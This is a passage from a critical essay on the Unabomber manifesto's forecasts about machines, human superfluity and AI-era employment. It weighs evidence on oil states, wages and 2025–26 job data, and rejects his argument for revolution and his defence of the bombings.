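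Such a backup would cost money every year and seem pointless in most years. Hospitals would have to employ doctors who sometimes worked without AI, and accept somewhat worse results on those days. A company that kept a backup would be at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't, unless the government required all of them to have one. Airlines already have to keep training pilots for emergencies that most will never face, and passengers pay for that training in their fares.

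## People made superfluous under a small elite

Kaczynski thought most people would be no better off even if humans kept control of the machines. In paragraph 174 he granted that an ordinary man might control private machines such as his car and computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems, as he believed it already did in 1995. Better techniques would also give the elite more control over everyone else, and because human work would no longer be needed, most of humanity would be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system".

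### Three kinds of elite

The fate of everyone else would depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might simply kill them. A humane one might use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would act as shepherds, meeting people's physical needs, giving each of them a wholesome hobby, and sending anyone who was dissatisfied for "treatment". Kaczynski thought this life would be so purposeless that the elite would have to engineer people to put up with it. He thought the engineered people might be happy, but he compared them to domestic animals.

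Much depends on what supporting the "burden" would cost. Giving everyone $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world economy now produces. If machines made the economy ten times larger, the same payments would take less than 3 per cent of output. An elite that rich would need a motive for murder other than cost, such as fear of a revolt or a wish for more land.

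Kaczynski's later theory of self-propagating systems gives a reason to doubt that an elite would keep supporting people who produced nothing, even if it cost little. If several elites were competing, one that supported them would have less to spend on the contest than a rival that let them starve. But a cost of 3 per cent is a small handicap. Rich countries already spend an average of about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, and they haven't been defeated by rivals that neglect their old people.

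The humane elite might not need propaganda. South Korean women now have fewer than one child on average, although their government has spent well over $200 billion trying to raise the birth rate. Governments worry about falling birth rates largely because they need workers and taxpayers. An elite that needed neither could just let the population shrink.

### If AI falls short

In paragraph 175 Kaczynski considered what would happen if computer scientists failed to build such machines. Machines would still take over more of the simple tasks, leaving a growing surplus of workers "at the lower levels of ability". Those who kept their jobs would need ever more training and have to be ever more reliable and docile, each working on one tiny slice of reality. Society might also encourage endless competition for prestige and power, which only a very few could win. He found it repellent that people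 could satisfy their need for power only by pushing many others out of the way.

He also imagined a mixture of these futures, in which machines do the important work and people are kept busy with the rest (176). They would shine each other's shoes, drive each other around in taxis and wait on each other's tables. He called this "a thoroughly contemptible way for the human race to end up" and expected people to turn to drugs, crime, cults and hate groups unless someone engineered them to accept it.

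Kaczynski's examples make the idea look worse than it has to be. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, for governments to spend some of the gains from AI on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services, where needs are going unmet. The arrangement resembles the one in paragraph 176, but work such as looking after someone with dementia is useful.

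Kuwait already has something like the arrangement Kaczynski described. About four in five working citizens have government jobs, many of which exist mainly to distribute oil revenue, while foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Kuwaitis complain about offices where little work gets done, but they have not turned to crime and cults on the scale he predicted.

### Why being needed might protect people

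Kaczynski claimed that nobody would need human work and that an elite might therefore get rid of people. He assumed, without saying so, that those in power treat ordinary people decently because they need their work.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar premise explicit. They argue that states and companies care about people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the position of the powerful by voting or rebelling. A government that lives on taxes collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools and keep its courts honest. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and laundry because rivals wanted to hire them.

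If AI did the work more cheaply, this spending would no longer pay. Drago and Laine grant that parents may still want human teachers for their children, but argue that states will have no economic reason to fund the schools. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect companies to stop catering to people who have lost their wages.

Kaczynski's premise is false as a general rule. Plantation owners in the American South needed the work of the people they enslaved, and treated them with great cruelty. Kuwait's economy depends on foreign workers who have few rights, while its citizens, whose work it could more easily do without, live well. Elites have a reason to keep people alive if they need their work, but workers can use that need to demand better treatment only if they are free to refuse to work. A more accurate premise is that elites usually treat people decently when those people can retaliate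 against mistreatment. Workers can do this by striking, and citizens without jobs may still be able to do it by voting or rebelling. Compassion must also matter, since many societies care for severely disabled people who could never threaten anyone.

### How oil states treat their people

Kulveit and colleagues compared a state living on AI profits to today's oil states, and Drago and Laine build their argument around this comparison. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect governments to behave more like oil states as they depend more on taxing AI companies.

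Oil wealth seems to help authoritarian governments last longer. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the research and found strong evidence for this. He noted that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. The findings on countries that were already democratic are mixed, and some studies suggest that oil makes their governments more stable. Dictatorships in Latin America may be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that they were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Almost all of this research compares countries that differ in many other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of oil.

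Oil-rich dictatorships also differ greatly in how they treat their people. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and from 1995 to 2014 both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

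Eibl and Hertog used British diplomatic records to find out why Oman's rulers became generous. Oil money alone had not made them so. In 1968 Sultan Said spent 75 per cent of his budget on defence and 0.8 per cent on education, and he told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it "educated the people". By then Marxist rebels in the south wanted to overthrow the monarchy, and in 1969 another group began organising discontented young people across the country. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos believed that development would prevent a revolution, and by 1973 Oman had 68 schools, up from three.

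Eibl and Hertog compared countries worldwide and found that oil states expanded health care and schooling after mass movements threatened to take over the central government. Secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states without such a threat. Separatist rebellions had no such effect, and neither did threats to the central government in countries without oil, where rulers had less money to buy people off.

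The Omanis got schools because they could threaten the sultan, although he had little need of their work. The elite's greater control over everyone else, which Kaczynski also expected, therefore matters as much as the loss of work. People whose work has lost its value can still frighten a ruler, unless he can find every organiser early or replace his soldiers with machines. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to let rulers do both.

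They also argue that a ruler who buys people off can go back to repression later. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to last longer, because cutting it would give a ruler's opponents something to rally around. Oman's history supports them up to a point. The army had defeated the southern rebels by 1976, but child deaths kept falling for decades. However, Qaboos still had reason to fear another revolt, and a ruler with good enough machines might not have that fear.

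### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Many economists doubt that people could become superfluous. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon may type faster than her secretary but still employ him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating.

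An invented example shows how far this argument holds. In an hour, a machine can write 100 reports or pack 200 boxes of food, while a woman can write one report or pack 20 boxes. She is a hundred times slower at writing but only ten times slower at packing. If the machine rents for $100 an hour, each box it packs costs 50 cents and each report it writes costs $1, so an employer would pay her up to $10 an hour to pack boxes but at most $1 an hour to write reports. She therefore packs boxes, which leaves the machine free to write, and earns up to $80 in an eight-hour day. That is more than enough if she needs $40 a day to live.

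Now suppose the machine's price falls to $20 an hour. Of the $40 she needs, $25 pays for things whose price depends on scarce land and energy, such as rent and heating. The other $15 buys things machines make, which become five times cheaper.

| | Machine at $100 an hour | Machine at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Most she can earn in a day by writing | $8 | $1.60 |
| Most she can earn in a day by packing | $80 | $16 |
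| Her daily cost of living | $40 | $28 |

Comparative advantage still applies at the lower price. She earns ten times as much by packing as by writing, and an employer gains by hiring her for slightly less than $16 a day, but she can't live on that wage.

The result depends on what she has to buy. If machines made everything she needed, her cost of living would fall to $8 and she would be as well off as before. But she could end up worse off if she needs land and energy, because the owners of machines also want them and may bid up their prices. The result also depends on the price of the machines. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs if computing power stayed scarce, because its owners would save it for the most valuable work. In the example, the machine would still cost $100 an hour and the woman would still earn $80 a day.

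Horses had a comparative advantage too, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but the work was no longer worth the cost of its feed and stabling.

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) raises the possibility of wages falling to subsistence level, or to nothing if human work couldn't compete. It also suggests that people might keep some simple jobs because humans use less energy than machines. This is possible, since a human body runs on about 100 watts, but someone who needs a heated home and a bus to work uses far more.

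*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) models an economy in which AI at first makes workers more productive and raises their pay. Once firms can replace workers with AI, they need fewer employees. A period of rising wages would therefore not prove that people were safe from becoming superfluous.

### Votes, ownership and redistribution

Unlike horses, people can vote and own property. If voters taxed the owners of machines and shared out the money, the woman in the example could live comfortably on $16 a day plus her share. Drago and Laine accept this, and think democracy is probably necessary to escape the problem. Their best example is Norway, which saved its oil money in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway, unlike most countries, had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before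 anyone found oil there.

It is harder to know whether democracy would survive if people's work lost its value. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) discusses a history of technology by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that industrial workers benefited from new machines partly because they organised and forced employers to share the gains. Workers who can't usefully strike have lost one way of doing that. Chesterman also argues that AI is moving power from governments to companies. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, said in November 2026 that she had "almost no confidence" in the federal government to deal with AI's effects on jobs (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*, 2026). But governments could still tax AI companies, whose data centres are hard to move.

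Voters also have no say over foreign governments. An accountant in Nairobi who loses her clients to an American AI company cannot vote for the American government that taxes the company. National redistribution could therefore leave most of humanity in the position Kaczynski described, even if every country with an AI industry were generous to its own citizens.

Owning shares could protect people without relying on a yearly vote. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) argues that owning AI capital could become the main source of economic control. Someone with enough shares in AI companies could lose her wages and still grow richer. But the richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so most people would gain little unless governments spread ownership more widely.

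Alaska has tried a modest version, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil money. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget shortfall, the governor cut the dividend by about half. Alaskans still receive it, but politicians argue over its size every year. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, concluded that handing over a small part of a country's oil wealth can trigger conflict, although handing over a large part can prevent it. They found that direct payments to people were the most effective at preventing conflict.

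Kaczynski would have called any such government a good shepherd. His definition of freedom excludes most people who earn a salary as well as people who live on a dividend, so a more useful test is whether people can remove the government that pays them. If they can, they have kept a kind of power that domestic animals lack and that his comparison ignores.

### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

AI has not made a large part of the population superfluous, but some people are finding it harder to start a career. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that Raimondo co-founded, published a report on missing white-collar jobs. According to Irwin and Brown, the report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. It also found that white-collar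 employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This is mostly because employers are not hiring white-collar workers, rather than because they are laying them off.

The report names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates may also have discouraged hiring, and companies may still be correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while it barely changed across the whole economy. This fits the idea that AI is taking over beginners' tasks, but the average includes the unusual hiring of 2021 and 2022. RAISE US also has ties to the AI industry, with Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic among its partners,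 according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that among new college graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment was initially down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them had gone into lower-paying industries. Others doubt that AI explains most of the trouble. *McKinsey Quarterly* cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, since beginners are harder to train from a distance. It also cites Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear effect of AI on the whole economy.

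AI may be affecting pay before it affects employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's AI. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations that used it most, but employment showed no detectable change. The loss was largest for the lowest earners and not significant for the highest. Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo. Their method assumes that wages in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which is doubtful after a pandemic and a burst of inflation.

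Most of this evidence does not match the surplus of less able workers that Kaczynski predicted in paragraph 175. Levanon (2026), in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, reported that AI was starting to eliminate office jobs while employers were short of blue-collar workers. That may change. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey forecast, estimate that the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs could account for more than 70 per cent of employment in declining occupations. They also expect about 85 per cent of growing jobs to require a credential or certificate, which fits Kaczynski's prediction that workers would need ever more training. But they think the economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* warns that standard statistics can miss the work new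 technologies create, so job losses may be easier to count than gains.

An early sign of people becoming superfluous would be industries producing more with fewer workers. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that finance, information and business services have been growing while cutting jobs since late 2022. Farming did the same for more than a century, but the people who left the farms could find other work because machines were still bad at most things.

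### The forecast in paragraph 177

Kaczynski admitted that his scenarios did not cover every possibility, but he could think of no plausible ones that were more attractive. He considered it "overwhelmingly probable" that if the industrial system survived another 40 to 100 years, it would by then have certain characteristics. Counting from 1995, that means between 2035 and 2095, so in 2026 one can only check whether events are moving in the direction he expected.

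Kaczynski predicted that people who are "integrated into the system and make it run" would depend more than ever on large organisations. This looks right so far, and it seems to hold for most other people too. Companies with at least 500 employees now provide more than half of private-sector jobs in the United States, up from slightly under half in 1995. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world.

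He also predicted that people would be more "socialized" than ever, meaning better trained to think and act as society demands. This is too vague to score because he named no measure for weighing conflicting examples. American teenagers drink and fight much less than they did in 1995, which might count in his favour, but a mob stormed the US Capitol in 2021, and political opponents increasingly disagree about what society demands.

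By then, he thought, people's physical and mental qualities would "to a significant extent" be engineered into them. If he meant genes, this has barely begun. Doctors can now edit the blood cells of people with sickle-cell disease, but very few patients have received such treatments, and their children do not inherit the edits. Drugs are more common. About one in nine American adults took medication for depression in 2023, and millions now use drugs that reduce their appetite. Kaczynski regarded antidepressants as a way of fitting people to society, but most people take these drugs to feel better or lose weight, and they can stop. He gave no threshold for "a significant extent", so nobody can settle whether this meets it.

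Kaczynski predicted that wild nature would survive only as remnants that scientists preserved and managed. In 2016 James Watson and colleagues estimated that the world had lost almost a tenth of its wilderness since the early 1990s, and that wilderness still covered about 23 per cent of the land. Wilderness is shrinking, as he expected, but nearly a quarter of the land is more than a remnant, and scientists manage very little of it. On his strict definition, which excludes any human interference, climate change might mean that no wild nature is left. If so, his forecast was already close to true when he made it.

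Kaczynski also expected genetic engineering to transform people and other organisms beyond recognition within a few centuries, and it is too early to check that prediction. In paragraph 178 he argued that technology was creating surroundings that humans had not evolved to live in, so either engineers would have to alter people or natural selection would do it slowly and painfully. He didn't consider that people could change the surroundings instead, as nineteenth-century reformers did when they shortened the working day because factory work was exhausting people.

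## From the critique to the call for revolution

Kaczynski spent most of his passage on the future predicting what industrial society would become. He ended it with a judgement, in the single sentence of paragraph 179, that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences".

In paragraph 182 he accepted that revolutionaries can't build the society they want. The French and Russian revolutionaries had failed at that ("fortunately!"), but they had destroyed the old order, and he wanted only to destroy the existing one. In paragraph 185 he answered worries about life without industry by saying "you can't eat your cake and have it too", a phrase that later helped the FBI identify him. In paragraph 195 he considered the risk that the industrial system would survive the attempt under the control of dictators. He thought the risk worth taking, because he saw the difference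 between a democratic industrial society and a dictatorial one as small compared with the difference between either and a society without industry.

### The premises he needed

Someone can find the future bleak and still not want to destroy anything. To get from his forecast to a revolution, Kaczynski needed four premises:

1. No industrial future would be acceptable.
2. No reform could make one acceptable.
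3. If the system is going to collapse, it had better collapse soon, because the disaster will be worse the larger the system has grown.
4. What people would gain from the collapse is worth the deaths it would cause.

Sympathetic summaries tend to leave out the fourth. Skrbina (2010), in *A Revolutionary for Our Times*, his introduction to *Technological Slavery*, gave the argument in five steps: humans evolved with simple tools; modern society is radically different and puts them under unprecedented stress; the stress will grow until the system moulds people completely to its needs; no reform can prevent this; therefore the system must end. Skrbina wrote that "the logic is sound", but the conclusion doesn't follow, because none of the steps compares the dehumanised future with what would follow a collapse. Similarly, a patient with an incurable disease should not accept a treatment that is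 likely to kill him sooner merely because nothing else works.

Kaczynski acknowledged in paragraph 167 that many people would die in a sudden collapse, since the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology, and that even a slow collapse would involve much suffering. He then gave three reasons why working for a collapse might not be cruel. First, revolutionaries could succeed only if the system was already in serious trouble, so they might be hastening a collapse that was coming anyway and making it less severe. Second, he wrote that many people valued freedom and dignity more than a long life, and that everyone has to die some time. Third, industrial society had shattered older cultures and damaged the environment, and he thought its survival might cause as much suffering as its collapse.

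A person may choose to risk his own life for freedom, but Kaczynski was deciding for people who had not asked him to, and this conflicts with his own principles. Freedom in his sense includes control over one's own food, and a revolution would take that control away from everyone it starved. He also argued that people can accept the risk of disease stoically because it is nobody's fault, but feel humiliated by threats that other people impose on them, and a famine caused by revolutionaries would be such a threat.

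### The moral premises Moen found

In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen argues that Kaczynski's conclusion comes mostly from moral premises he never stated. The manifesto contains so many claims about history and psychology that a reader can easily miss these premises.

Moen grants much of Kaczynski's factual case. He agrees that technology has changed human life very quickly, that many of the changes are bad, and that people know very little about the long-term effects of what they now use. Nobody could have predicted that the printing press would set off the Reformation. Moen also accepts that people can't control what they can't predict, and that competition would make control difficult even if they could predict the effects.

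He points out that supporters of human enhancement have similar worries. Bostrom fears that rivals will use powerful AI before anyone knows how to handle it. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argue that our moral instincts evolved in small tribes armed with spears and clubs, and are dangerous in a world with modern weapons.

Moen rejects the way Kaczynski weighs technology's benefits against its harms. Kaczynski says a lot about the harms and hardly anything about vaccines, sewers, painkillers or recorded music. He may have thought the benefits too familiar to mention, but Moen suspects that he gave them little or no value, because he treated the hardships they relieve, such as disease, as things people could bear stoically. He gave no value even to the legal freedom to live in the woods, as he did, because society had granted it. By such standards, nothing could count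 in industrial society's favour. Moen can't tell what moral theory these standards are based on. Kaczynski might have valued naturalness, struggle, freedom or fulfilment above all, but he never said which, or why technology could threaten it but not promote it.

Moen adds a factual assumption to these. Kaczynski thought that industrial society could lead only to extinction or to a life like that in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose contented citizens have been engineered to fit their roles. He gave no good argument against other outcomes, and his confidence is odd in someone who believed that no society can predict its own development.

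People have nothing to lose by fighting industrial society if it offers little that is really good and leads only to extinction or servitude, and if life without industry contains little that is really bad. Moen compares this fight to escaping from a concentration camp, which is worth attempting even if the odds are poor and the suffering great, because everything good is outside. He therefore thinks the conclusion depends on ranking any non-industrial world, however ruined, above any industrial one. If a few industrial futures might be good, the amount of suffering and the chance of success matter again.

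There is good evidence for Moen's reading. In paragraph 2, Kaczynski granted that the system might eventually achieve "a low level of physical and psychological suffering", but he still rejected it. However, his claim that an early collapse would be smaller doesn't depend on this ranking. It is an argument about how many people would die, and it became stronger when he later argued that competition would destroy almost all complex life. Someone who believed that could value vaccines as highly as Moen does and still hope for an early collapse.

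### The cost in lives

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026. Nobody knows exactly how many of them farmers could feed without industry, but some limits are known. The geographer Vaclav Smil calculated in 2011 that the farming methods of 1900, when hardly anyone used manufactured nitrogen fertiliser, would feed roughly 3 billion people if farmers applied them to all of today's cropland. That figure is generous to Kaczynski, because farmers in 1900 still relied on industry for their tools and for the railways and steamships that carried their grain. The world had about a billion people in 1800, before most of it had industrialised. Skrbina, who would like to return to the technology of about the year 1200, puts the population then at about 400 million.

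Comparing expected deaths shows how sure of disaster Kaczynski would have to be to justify a collapse by the lives it would save. Suppose that industrial society, if it continues, will kill everyone with probability *p* and otherwise cause no disaster. If *N* people are alive and farming without industry can feed *F* of them, a sudden collapse kills *N* − *F* people, while letting industrial society continue kills *pN* on average. The collapse therefore kills fewer people on average only if *p* is greater than (*N* − *F*)/*N*.

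| Farming without industry could feed | People left without food | Collapse kills fewer only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion (methods of 1900 on today's cropland) | 5.3 billion | 64% |
| 1 billion (the population of 1800) | 7.3 billion | 88% |
| 0.4 billion (the population of 1200) | 7.9 billion | 95% |

Here *p* is the chance that everyone dies despite all efforts to prevent it, so Kaczynski's first two premises must both hold. Someone who was 80 per cent sure that industry would end in extinction unless people reformed it, and 80 per cent sure that reform would fail, would only just reach the 64 per cent in the first row. To reach the 88 per cent in the second row, they would have to be about 94 per cent sure of each. These figures hold only if a collapse would certainly remove the danger. If it had only an even chance of doing so, the figure in the first row would rise to 78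 per cent. The table also leaves out deaths from lack of insulin, antibiotics or clean water, and from fighting over the remaining food.

Kaczynski's point about an early collapse can be tested in the same way. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If farming after a collapse could feed 3 billion people, a collapse at the peak would kill 7.3 billion and a collapse now would kill 5.3 billion. An early collapse would save lives on average only if the chance of a later one was above 73 per cent. Kaczynski wrote only of "a good chance". After the peak the population should slowly fall, so further delay would no longer increase the number of deaths.

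One objection is that extinction would also prevent all later generations from living, so even a small risk of it might outweigh billions of deaths. But this is equally a reason to try every other way of reducing the risk, and most of them don't involve killing more than half of humanity. Kaczynski was also in a weak position to make the objection, because he conceded in paragraph 212 that industry might one day return and saw no use in worrying about events 500 or 1,000 years away. He accepted that a revolution might not last, even though he had rejected reforms for that reason.

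Kaczynski feared more than extinction. If the alternative to collapse is a world of comfortable but powerless people, keeping the technological system kills nobody, and no value of *p* supports his case. He would then have to say that freedom for 3 billion survivors was worth the deaths of 5.3 billion others, which is the ranking Moen objects to.

Fulano (1996) made a related criticism in *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, published in *Fifth Estate*, a Detroit paper that was also hostile to industrial technology. Kaczynski had warned that switching off the machines would one day amount to suicide. Fulano replied that people already depended on them that heavily, and that Kaczynski was recommending this suicide.

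### Skrbina's defence

Skrbina offers a way to keep most of the critique without the famine. In 2019 he told the physicist Stephen Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that nations could agree to roll technology back gradually, over about a hundred years. He put the burden of proof on people who want to keep developing technology. In 2010 he had written that Henry Ford could not have foreseen the road deaths his cars would cause, and that the inventors of aerosol propellants could not have foreseen the damage to the ozone layer. Such mistakes become more dangerous as technologies become more powerful. When Hsu's co-host raised evidence that people now live longer and suffer less violence, Skrbina eventually answered that a perfect prison would keep everyone safe too. In *On the Question of Technological Slavery* (2015), he described the choice as "big, but survivable, pain now, or catastrophic pain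 later".

Skrbina's argument is better than Kaczynski's, because he takes the deaths seriously and asks for caution in proportion to the danger. Regulators already expect drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. But the burden of proof also applies to Skrbina's proposal. No one has tried to take industry away from 8 billion people, and the effects would be at least as hard to predict as those of a new invention.

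Reducing the population from 8.3 billion to 400 million in a century would mean halving it about every 23 years. By a rough calculation, more than a billion people would still be alive in a hundred years even if fertility rates everywhere fell to South Korea's tomorrow and life expectancy stayed the same. Skrbina's plan would therefore need even fewer births, or many early deaths, or farming much better than in 1200. His description of a gradual retreat as "relatively benign" seems optimistic.

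The agreement between nations is also a problem. Hsu objected that a country which gave up advanced technology would be at the mercy of those that kept it. Skrbina replied that governments could retreat step by step and check on one another, as they do in nuclear disarmament. But if they can do that for all modern technology, they can surely do it for a few dangerous kinds, which would make reform possible. Skrbina's plan makes the revolution more humane, but it gives up the premise that reform is impossible, which was supposed to make revolution necessary. Kaczynski kept that premise, and in paragraph 167 he called it naive to expect an orderly retreat.

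Skrbina wrote of the killings in 2010 that the tactics "were deplorable", that he did not endorse them, and that Kaczynski deserved his life sentence. He asked readers to judge the ideas separately. In his 2015 essay he went further, asking why killing by an institution causes so much less outrage than killing by one man. His example was an American helicopter strike in Afghanistan that had killed five people, three of them children according to local officials. He thought nothing could be gained from the Afghan deaths, but that Kaczynski's actions, however deplorable, had forced people to discuss technology. He concluded that people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won".

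Skrbina is right to ask for consistency, but condemning both is also consistent. Kaczynski gained readers but did not achieve his goal of ending industrial society.

Hsu asked whether someone who fully accepted Kaczynski's thesis could still condemn the bombings. Skrbina conceded that in principle it could be right to kill some people to save most of humanity. He added that he had never made that argument, and that most reasonable thinkers would say there was still time to act in other ways. The concession does little to justify Kaczynski's bombings, because it covers only killings that prevent the catastrophe, and killing Hugh Scrutton outside his computer shop made nobody safer.

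Two other things Skrbina said in the interview are wrong. He described the victims as leading figures in technology. Some were prominent, but Steven Jones points out in BackStory's *Segment from Man vs. the Machine* that Kaczynski's targets included people who sold computers in shops. Kaczynski also injured a secretary and a student. Skrbina also said that Kaczynski's writings never advocated violence, but paragraph 96 of the manifesto defends the killings as necessary.

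### Whether he had to kill to be read

In that paragraph Kaczynski argued that freedom of the press is of little use to an ordinary person. Anyone with a little money can print an essay or put it on the Internet, he wrote, but the mass media will swamp it. He thought a publisher would probably have turned the manifesto down, and that if one had accepted it, few people would have read it and most of them would soon have forgotten it. He wrote that to make a lasting impression, "we've had to kill people". He was writing in the name of a group, the Freedom Club, but he was its only member, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* notes.

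The dates make this motive hard to believe. Kaczynski sent his first bomb in 1978, and Scrutton had been dead for more than nine years when Kaczynski offered to stop killing in return for publication. Fulano thought the paragraph sounded like an excuse invented long afterwards for "wayward grudge killings", and even Skrbina guesses that Kaczynski had no such plan at the start. Psychiatric evidence also suggests a more personal motive. Chase's *Harvard and the Making of the Unabomber* (2000) quotes Sally Johnson, the psychiatrist who examined Kaczynski for the court in 1998, who wrote that he had "intertwined" his belief that society was bad with an intense anger at his family. Kaczynski may well have wanted readers by 1995, but that doesn't explain the previous 17 years of bombings.

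Kaczynski was partly right about publishers and readers. Fulano admitted that *Fifth Estate* would have rejected the text as too long, too badly written and too confused. At *What Can We Learn from the Unabomber?*, a 2013 panel at the SXSW festival in Austin, the philosopher Peter Ludlow argued against Skrbina that the manifesto had nothing to teach. According to NBC News' *Tech vs. society*, Ludlow told an audience of 400 or 500 that more than five people had come only because Kaczynski "had killed a bunch of people".

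But the attention the killings brought Kaczynski did his argument little good. Lossin (2022) recalls in *What We're Still Getting Wrong About the Unabomber* that the Washington Post printed the essay to prevent another bombing and end the manhunt. Fulano observed that few people read more than excerpts, while others sold sweatshirts and bumper stickers with jokes about its author. Skrbina complained that *Time* ran a cover story after the arrest without discussing the substance of Kaczynski's thinking at all. He saw such coverage as a deliberate attempt to suppress dangerous ideas. A simpler explanation is that Kaczynski had killed three people, and most readers wanted to know about the killings.

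The murders also kept some readers away. Skrbina and Kaczynski spent two years looking for an American publisher for Kaczynski's later writings. Skrbina told NBC News that editors were interested at first but reported a few weeks later that their management had refused. Fulano added that the bombings gave the authorities another pretext to harass and watch activists, some of whom shared Kaczynski's concerns.

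Ellul had won readers for much the same ideas without hurting anyone, and Kaczynski was one of those readers. Hsu suggested to Skrbina that Skrbina was, in a sense, the instrument Kaczynski had tried to create by killing people, a philosopher at a leading university who would write about his ideas. Skrbina answered that the ideas went back thousands of years and were not Kaczynski's. If so, people could have found them elsewhere, and Kaczynski did not need to kill anyone to make them known.

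Even if Kaczynski could not have won a large audience without killing people, he had no right to one. Most authors have few readers, and Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray owed him nothing. If his explanation in paragraph 96 is true, he killed them for publicity, and the package that killed Murray was addressed to another man. Kaczynski complained that strangers in distant offices make decisions about people who have no say in them, but he did the same to his victims from a cabin in Montana.

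Moen worried that discussing the ideas at all might help make violence an effective way of spreading them. He went ahead because the ideas were already famous, and he thought it would be worse if no one criticised them carefully.

### What can stand without the revolution

A reader can accept most of Kaczynski's critique without accepting his call for revolution. Someone who believes that people need real control over their lives, that inventions turn from options into necessities, and that competition makes restraint difficult could conclude that governments should regulate technology much more strictly. Someone who fears that people will drift into dependence on machines or become superfluous could conclude the same. These are all reasons to change how people use technology, but they do not show that a world without industry would be better.

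These beliefs don't commit anyone to a particular remedy either. Bostrom and Savulescu want more research into threats to humanity's survival, stronger institutions and closer cooperation between countries, and Moen finds their approach far more promising than Kaczynski's. Savulescu also favours more surveillance and, if it becomes feasible, biological changes to make people more moral. Kaczynski would have seen that as the future he was trying to prevent. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted by Blaze Media, acknowledges the risks of rapid innovation but thinks it was a mistake to believe people could force themselves backward. He thinks they still have "many degrees of freedom" in the futures they choose.

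The claim that reform is impossible is more closely tied to the call for revolution, but someone can accept the claim and still reject revolution. He may think, as Jacobi did, that a revolution would fail for the same reasons as a reform, or he may think it would cause too many deaths to be justified. Ellul was nearly as gloomy as Kaczynski about technique, but he never called for anyone to bring industrial society down.

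The belief that no industrial society could be worth living in is the hardest to separate from the call for revolution, because it makes almost any harm seem acceptable. But people who find industrial life degrading can act on that belief without forcing it on others. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, in communities that decide which machines to allow, and most of their children choose to stay when they grow up. They use hospitals and sell to markets that other people run, so they are not free by Kaczynski's definition. They have still kept much of the practical work and small-scale community life he valued, without causing anyone to starve.

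## Technologists and mainstream writers who quote him on AI

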